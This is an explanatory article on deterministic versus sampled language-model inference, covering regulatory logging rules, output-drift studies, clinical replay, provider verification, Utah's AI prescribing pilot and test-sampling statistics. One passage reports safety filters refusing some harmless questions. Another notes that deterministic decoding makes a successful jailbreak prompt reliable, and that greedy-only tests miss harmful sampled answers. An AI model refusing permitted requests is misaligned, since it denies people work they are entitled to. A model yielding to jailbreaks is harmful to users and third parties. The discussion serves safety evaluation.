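The rules described here mainly require records of what a system did, steady accuracy, and human review. Some of these are easier to provide if the operator can replay a run. None of the rules requires two runs to produce the same text, though a hospital or bank that pays for deterministic inference may believe that its regulator does.

### The EU AI Act

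Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act has more specific logging rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include when each use starts and ends, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even these rules don't require logging a random seed or being able to repeat the search, so a system can sample its output and still keep the logs that Article 12 describes.

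*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. If a nurse wrongly assumed that a doctor had checked a summary, rerunning the model would not reveal that mistake.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects". Consistency here refers to how well the system performs, so a system that gets 95% of cases right in both January and June meets this description even if it phrases every answer differently.

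Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The measures it suggests, such as backups and fail-safe plans, limit the effects of a fault but would not make output identical between runs, though a lawyer could argue that such variation is an inconsistency. A diagnosis that changes when a doctor rewords the question looks like a more serious robustness problem than a comma that changes between runs.

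The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of this. *Recital 74*, on the same European Commission site, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness rules.

Neither article applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case mention aviation equipment as another example, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2028 date applies only to products in section A of the Act's first annex. Aircraft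 and cars are in section B, which leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own law.

### Banks, medical devices, aircraft and cars

The Financial Stability Board asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making", the Bank for International Settlements for clear accountability, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission for proper documentation of outcomes. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) quote these requirements in *LLM Output Drift* and write that financial regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs, but the quoted phrases don't support this.

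"Consistent" comes closest to requiring repeatability, but it describes decisions. Two loan applicants with the same finances should get the same decision even if they word their applications differently, whereas repeatability only means that the same input produces the same output.

Khatchadourian and Franco also cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of banks' models, as requiring independent validation, monitoring and documentation. Replaying a run would help a validator investigate a surprising result, but the validator also has to establish whether the model's results are good enough for their purpose.

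In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes in advance, explain how they will test them and assess the risks. An updated model will usually give different output for some inputs, so the FDA's concern is whether the device remains safe and effective, not whether every output stays the same.

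DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to code and tests, and to provide more evidence where a failure would be more dangerous. ISO 26262, for cars, also has stricter requirements for greater hazards. Repeatability is especially useful here because a test with one expected result is hard to interpret if the software responds differently each time. But repeatedly passing a test does not show that the software is safe on other inputs.

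| Demand | Where it appears | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event logs | AI Act, Article 12 | A complete record of each run |
| Consistent accuracy and robustness | AI Act, Article 15 | Correctness, and stability under rewording |
| Consistent and traceable decisions | Financial Stability Board | The same decision for equivalent cases, and records |
| Independent validation | SR 11-7 | Tests of correctness, with replay as an aid |
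| Safe updates | FDA guidance | Tests of correctness before and after the change |
| Requirements traced to tests | DO-178C | Correctness, with repeatable tests as an aid |

### Output drift in finance

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often five models gave identical outputs across repeated runs of financial tasks. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote SQL database queries and summarised information for clients. Each model ran each task 16 times at each temperature, with a fixed seed. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

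| Model | Questions about filings | SQL queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and that GPT-OSS-120B is unsuitable however an operator configures it. The experiment can't show this because each model ran on only one service, Qwen locally and the others on IBM's cloud. Differences in kernels, batching or other software could therefore explain some of the variation. vLLM's developers have since tested GPT-OSS-120B in their batch-invariant mode. Both authors work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two top models.

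Sixteen identical outputs are weak evidence of perfect repeatability. Khatchadourian and Franco calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. They also acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

An agent can reach the same decision each time it runs but take different steps to get there. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on two invented workflows, one for suspicious transactions and one for faulty data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

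In one case, a trade had a negative price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. A bank that compared only the final decisions would miss this difference. Conversely, in three cases of the transaction task, GPT-OSS-20B used the same sequence of tools in every run but did not always reach the same decision.

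These percentages don't rank the models fairly. Local models had eight runs per case and hosted ones had three, which gave the local models more chances to give inconsistent decisions. The software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the data agent's answer, so some of the agreement may come from this default. For Claude, the software never sent Anthropic a temperature, although its logs recorded zero, so Claude's agreement rates don't describe greedy decoding.

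### Replaying a clinical summary

Suppose the drug mix-up described earlier happens in a hospital, where a model's summary names hydroxyzine for a patient who takes hydralazine. A doctor notices the mistake three weeks later. The hospital needs to know what the doctor originally saw, what the model received and why it chose the wrong name.

The hospital can answer the first question from the saved summary and the second from the saved input. If it kept only the patient's number and reran the model on the current record, the input might have changed, because someone could have added test results or corrected the medication list.

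Replay helps with the third question. If a replay reproduces the mistake, engineers can change one setting and run it again. If they remove the repetition penalty and the model correctly writes "hydralazine", they know on a repeatable system that the penalty made the difference in this case. If the output could vary between identical runs, the correction might be due to chance.

The table lists what the hospital would need to keep. It adds advice on replaying agents, from Khatchadourian and from Hydari and Iqbal, to the fields that *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes for each request.

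| What to keep | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input, including hidden instructions and retrieved records | The patient's record may have changed |
| The exact weights and tokenizer | A provider may update a model without renaming it |
| The decoding rule and the settings actually sent | A log may contain a setting that never reached the model |
| The seed or generator state | It fixes the random draws |
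| The serving software, GPU driver and kernel settings | They affect the order of addition |
| The type and number of GPUs | They affect rounding and how sums are split |
| Tool responses, errors and retries | A live database may return something else |
| The original output | The replay needs something to match |

Without batch-invariant kernels, the hospital would also have to recreate the batch in which the server processed the request. Hashes of the input and output save space and can show whether a file has changed, but an investigator can't recover the file's original contents from them.

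Keeping the output is much easier than keeping everything needed to replay it. A million summaries of 3,000 characters each take about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The hospital needs only one copy of the weights per model version, but it also has to keep suitable GPUs and old software working for as long as it may need to investigate. If it uses a commercial model through an API, it can't keep the weights, and replay becomes impossible once the provider retires the model.

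The hospital should therefore keep the input and output even if it can replay the model. It could also save the scores of the top few tokens at each step, so that a reviewer could see whether "hydroxyzine" scored slightly or far above "hydralazine" without a rerun. Even with the saved scores or a replay, someone has to compare the summary with the patient's record to establish that it was wrong.

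### Checking a provider by repeating its work

A customer may want proof that a provider ran the model it advertised and not a cheaper one. If inference is exactly repeatable, another party can check by running the same request. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues describe a service built on this idea, developed by their employer, Eigen Labs.

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, software, GPU type, decoding rule and seed.
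2. The provider runs the request and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt.
3. For a limited time, anyone can dispute the answer.
4. If someone does, a group of verifiers reruns the request on protected hardware, and each verifier votes on whether the result matches byte for byte.
5. If fewer than two thirds report a match, the provider loses money it has deposited.

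The seed makes this work with sampling as well as greedy decoding. In a test on two H100 machines, all 10,000 runs matched. None matched between an A100 and an H100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the provider. The test compared logits as well as tokens, and the logits from the two GPU types differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text may often have been the same.

Most answers never need a rerun if the penalty is large enough. Let $G$ be the provider's gain from cheating, $S$ the deposit it would lose and $\pi$ the chance that someone catches it. Cheating loses money on average when

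$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S < 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}$$

If a provider could gain $100 by cheating and would lose $9,900 if caught, anything above a 1% chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable. (One of the paper's figures gives the threshold as $G/S$, which is slightly too high.)

The scheme depends on reliable hardware as well as honest people. During testing, faulty memory made some results unrepeatable, which could have cost an honest provider its deposit. Eigen Labs responded by requiring error-correcting memory. The paper's account of privacy is also unclear, which would matter for patient records. It states that the provider never sees the unencrypted data, but the procedure it describes has the provider encrypt the request and answer only after running the model.

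Ribeiro Alves and colleagues use "correctness" to mean that the answer came from the declared computation. If the hospital's model wrote "hydroxyzine" and every verifier's copy did too, the wrong summary would pass verification. The scheme is most useful where two parties distrust each other, as in a disputed insurance claim, and a hospital that runs its own model has less need for it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

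In October 2026, Utah began testing an AI prescribing system whose main safeguards don't depend on repeatable text. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments under physician oversight. The AI uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, only to adults, and not for severe acne.

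Physician review of the AI's prescriptions decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The short list limits the harm a bad output can do. A model that writes free text could name any drug, whereas this system can at worst choose the wrong acne treatment or treat something that isn't acne. If two runs explain the same choice in different words, the patient's treatment is the same. Physician review checks whether the choice was right, which repeating the run would not do.

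Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure allows nearly 4 disagreements per 100 patients and doesn't show how serious they were. Another Utah pilot, from Legion Health, sets a threshold for moving to the next stage. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals of psychiatric prescriptions, which allows at most four disagreements. The AI must also refer patients to a human clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidality or mania.

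The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs. It does not exempt the company from federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review is still an open question.

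The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to this kind of delegation even for refills. In a letter about an earlier pilot run by Doctronic, it argued that each refill requires a new clinical assessment, including checks for side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase and that the pilot assessed the risk of any disagreement between them and the AI. The board's concern also applies to a system that always gives the same answer to the same request. If a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last refill, that system will renew the drug again unless someone gives it the new test result.

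## Testing one output and testing many

A team testing a greedy system will usually run each prompt once, because a second run should give the same text. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that running each prompt only once hides much of what a model can do, and that developers should not make deterministic inference the default.

### The case against deterministic inference

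Their argument runs as follows:

1. For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over answers, not a single answer.
2. Greedy decoding returns only one answer.
3. That answer doesn't show how much probability the model gives to others, including better ones and harmful ones.
4. A team that looks only at greedy answers can therefore underestimate both the model's abilities and its risks.
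5. Developers should aim for a stable distribution of answers with a stable meaning, not for identical text.

Suppose a model samples a harmful answer to some prompt with probability 0.01, but its greedy answer is harmless. Testing only the greedy answer would miss this risk. Someone who asks for 16 samples has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of getting at least one harmful answer.

Joshi and colleagues still accept deterministic inference for debugging, for checking that a software change hasn't altered results, and for reinforcement learning that needs exact agreement between sampler and trainer.

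### One greedy answer against several samples

In their first experiment, 17 models labelled sentences from GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark, and reworded versions of the same sentences. On the reworded sentences, GPT-4o kept 75% to 84% of its original accuracy with greedy decoding, and 87% to 93% when the researchers drew ten samples and took the most common label. In a second experiment, on sentiment and sarcasm, the most common of 16 labels beat the greedy label by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models. For Llama 3 70B, the gain was at most about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

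The other experiments used several samples in different ways:

| Task | Model | One greedy answer | Several samples | Rule for several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that follow every instruction | Llama 3 | 48% succeed | 64% succeed | Best of 8, chosen by score |
| Mathematics and common-sense reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% correct | 82% correct | At least one of 16 is correct |
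| Requests for harmful help | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% harmful | 28% harmful | At least one of 8 is harmful |

None of these results compares one greedy answer with one sampled answer, so they mix the effect of randomness with the effect of extra tries. The summary test used the same scores to pick the best summary and to judge whether it had succeeded. In the reasoning test, one correct answer among 16 counts as a success, but an operator who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell which of the 16 to use.

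The safety result has the same problem, because the totals don't show how the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of producing harm, a 28% risk over eight samples would mean a 4% risk per sample, barely above the greedy figure of 3%. If the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, the average risk per sample could be much higher.

The numbers are also doubtful. Joshi and colleagues refer to "simulated values" in the caption for the reasoning results and to "our simulations" in the caption for the safety results, and they label a chart of the sentiment and sarcasm results a placeholder. The numbers illustrate the argument but are poor evidence of the size of the effects.

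### A thousand repeatable runs

The argument is an objection to testing a single path, not to repeatable computation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the randomness of sampling from the rounding differences of a busy server, but they later describe greedy decoding as the kind of deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels promote. Those kernels make the logits repeatable, and the operator still decides how to choose tokens. A team can run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, see how the answers vary, and still reproduce any one of them.

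Repeatability helps engineers most when a failure is rare. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, engineers who recorded the seed can reproduce it in one run, provided the logits are the same. Without the seed, they will need 1,000 more runs on average to see it again.

They also point out that determinism makes an attack reliable, because a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards once will do so every time. This is a real drawback of greedy decoding. With sampling, the operator can give each request a new, secret seed. A prompt that worked once may then fail on the next attempt, and the operator can still replay the successful attack by reusing its seed.

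### When the system has only one path

Greedy testing is enough for the exact prompts in the test if the deployed system always decodes greedily and its logits never change. The system then has only one answer to each prompt, so if that answer is harmless, users never see the harmful answers that sampling would have found.

But users rarely send those exact prompts, and a greedy answer can change with the wording. To judge the system, the team has to know how often its answer stays the same when the request changes slightly.

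*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

From $c$ correct answers in six runs, the researchers estimated the chance that four runs would all be correct:

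$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A question with five correct answers out of six scores 83% for one correct try but 5/15, or 33%, for four correct tries. A family's score is the product of its four questions' four-try scores, so it estimates the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
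| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries at a question had to be correct. A lower score is unavoidable with so many tries. If Gemini 4 Neon's failures had been spread evenly and independently over its runs, it would have got all 16 right only 59% of the time. It did better because its failures were concentrated in a few questions.

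GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to a deterministic system. Its scores for one try, any of four tries and all four tries are almost the same, so its tries at a given question nearly always all succeeded or all failed. It still fell short on 7.6% of families, because it could answer three versions of a question and fail the fourth.

Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. If greedy answers follow the same pattern, a team that tested only one question from such a family would usually see a correct answer and miss the failure.

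The models ran at their providers' default settings, not with greedy decoding. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the failure rates are probably higher than for everyday requests. Some versions of a question have different correct answers, so the test covers more than rewording.

### How many tests are enough

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs show no failure is

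$$(1-p)^n$$

A failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will escape 100 runs about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is 0.905. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. A clean result from 100 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. On a service with 10,000 requests a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about ten failures daily.

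The team also has to decide how to divide its runs among prompts. With $m$ prompts and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the failure rate differs between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much results vary between runs of the same prompt. For a fixed total of $mk$ runs, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as the number of prompts grows. New prompts therefore give a better estimate of the overall rate than repeats do.

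For a repeatable greedy system, $\sigma_w^2$ is zero, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Suppose such a system always fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. Running 30 prompts 100 times each would miss the problem 97% of the time, while running 3,000 different prompts once each would miss it about 5% of the time. These figures assume the test prompts resemble those users will send.

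Repeated runs of a sampled system instead show whether a known failure happens every time or only sometimes. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. The rest came from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

### How refusals vary

Safety tests often record whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again. Joshi and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely to 68% of prompts both under greedy decoding and in all eight samples. For another 26%, the greedy answer was safe but at least one sample was harmful. A test of only the greedy answers would have counted both groups as safe. Sampling at a higher temperature could expose more prompts like those in the second group. These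 percentages are among the figures the paper describes as simulations, so their exact values mean little.

Refusals of harmless requests can vary too. Kelly and colleagues report that safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to their easy questions. The blocked answers came from six families of questions. About 53 of the 144 runs in those families ended in a refusal, so the model still answered most of the time. The published totals don't show whether wording or chance determined which runs were refused.

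A safety team testing a sampled system should report the share of runs that end in refusal, measured at the temperature users will get. If the system uses greedy decoding, the team should instead report the share of reworded prompts that the system refuses.

### One answer by majority vote

An operator can also use many samples in the deployed system and return one answer. In majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency when the samples contain chains of reasoning, software extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one. If there are two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability $q$, an odd number $n$ of votes gives the correct answer with probability

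$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

| Chance that one sample is correct | 9 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes the most common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. Joshi and colleagues suggest that voting can almost always give the correct answer even when single samples are correct only 30% of the time. That is impossible with two options, but with more, a correct answer that appears in 40% of samples can still win if the wrong samples disagree with one another.

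Voting also makes answers more repeatable. If a model chooses one of two answers with probability 0.8, two unseeded samples agree 68% of the time, but two separate 15-sample votes agree about 99% of the time. An operator who can't control the provider's kernels can therefore get nearly repeatable decisions by voting. With fixed logits, recorded seeds and a fixed rule for ties, the vote is exactly repeatable.

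Strong recent models have little to gain from voting on easy questions. A vote among four samples can be correct only if at least one of them is, so the second column of figures in the table of model scores gives an upper limit. Gemini 4 Neon could gain at most 1.1 points over a single try. It averaged 9,852 thinking tokens per answer, so four samples would take about 39,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could gain up to 14.9 points. Harder questions may leave more room for improvement.

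The number of votes needed depends on the question. Joshi and colleagues report the largest gains where samples were moderately divided, and almost none where they nearly all agreed or were split evenly. An operator could start with a few samples and draw more only if those disagree. Measurements other than votes can need more runs. Arthur averaged the length of three models' reasoning over repeated runs and compared it with people's reaction times. The correlation took 8 to 19 runs to settle, depending on the model.

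### One text by minimum Bayes risk decoding

Two long summaries almost never match word for word, so a vote between whole texts would usually produce no winner. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method Eikema and Aziz prefer for translation, replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity, $u$. From $n$ samples, it returns the one with the highest total similarity to the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

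If $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting.

The choice of similarity measure matters a lot. Suppose a model writes three versions of a line about the patient who takes hydralazine. The table scores each version in two ways, by the words it shares with the other two and by matches in drug, dose and frequency.

| Sample | Shared words | Matching facts |
|---|---|---|
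| hydralazine 25 mg twice daily | 7 | 5 |
| 25 mg hydralazine, two times a day | 5 | 5 |
| hydroxyzine 25 mg twice daily | 6 | 4 |

Counting shared words ranks the line with the wrong drug above a correct line that is phrased differently. Comparing facts ranks the line with the wrong drug last, but the software still needs a fixed rule to choose between the two correct lines.

After generating $n$ samples, the method has to compare every pair, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons if similarity is the same in both directions. Ten samples need 45 comparisons and 100 need 4,950. The comparisons take little compute if the software counts words, but a lot if another language model makes each one.

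Both methods discard the minority answers, which may contain the only sign of a problem. A hospital that chooses a drug name by a vote among the model's samples should record the count, so that a 9 to 7 result goes to a pharmacist and doesn't look as certain as 16 to 0. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every sample.
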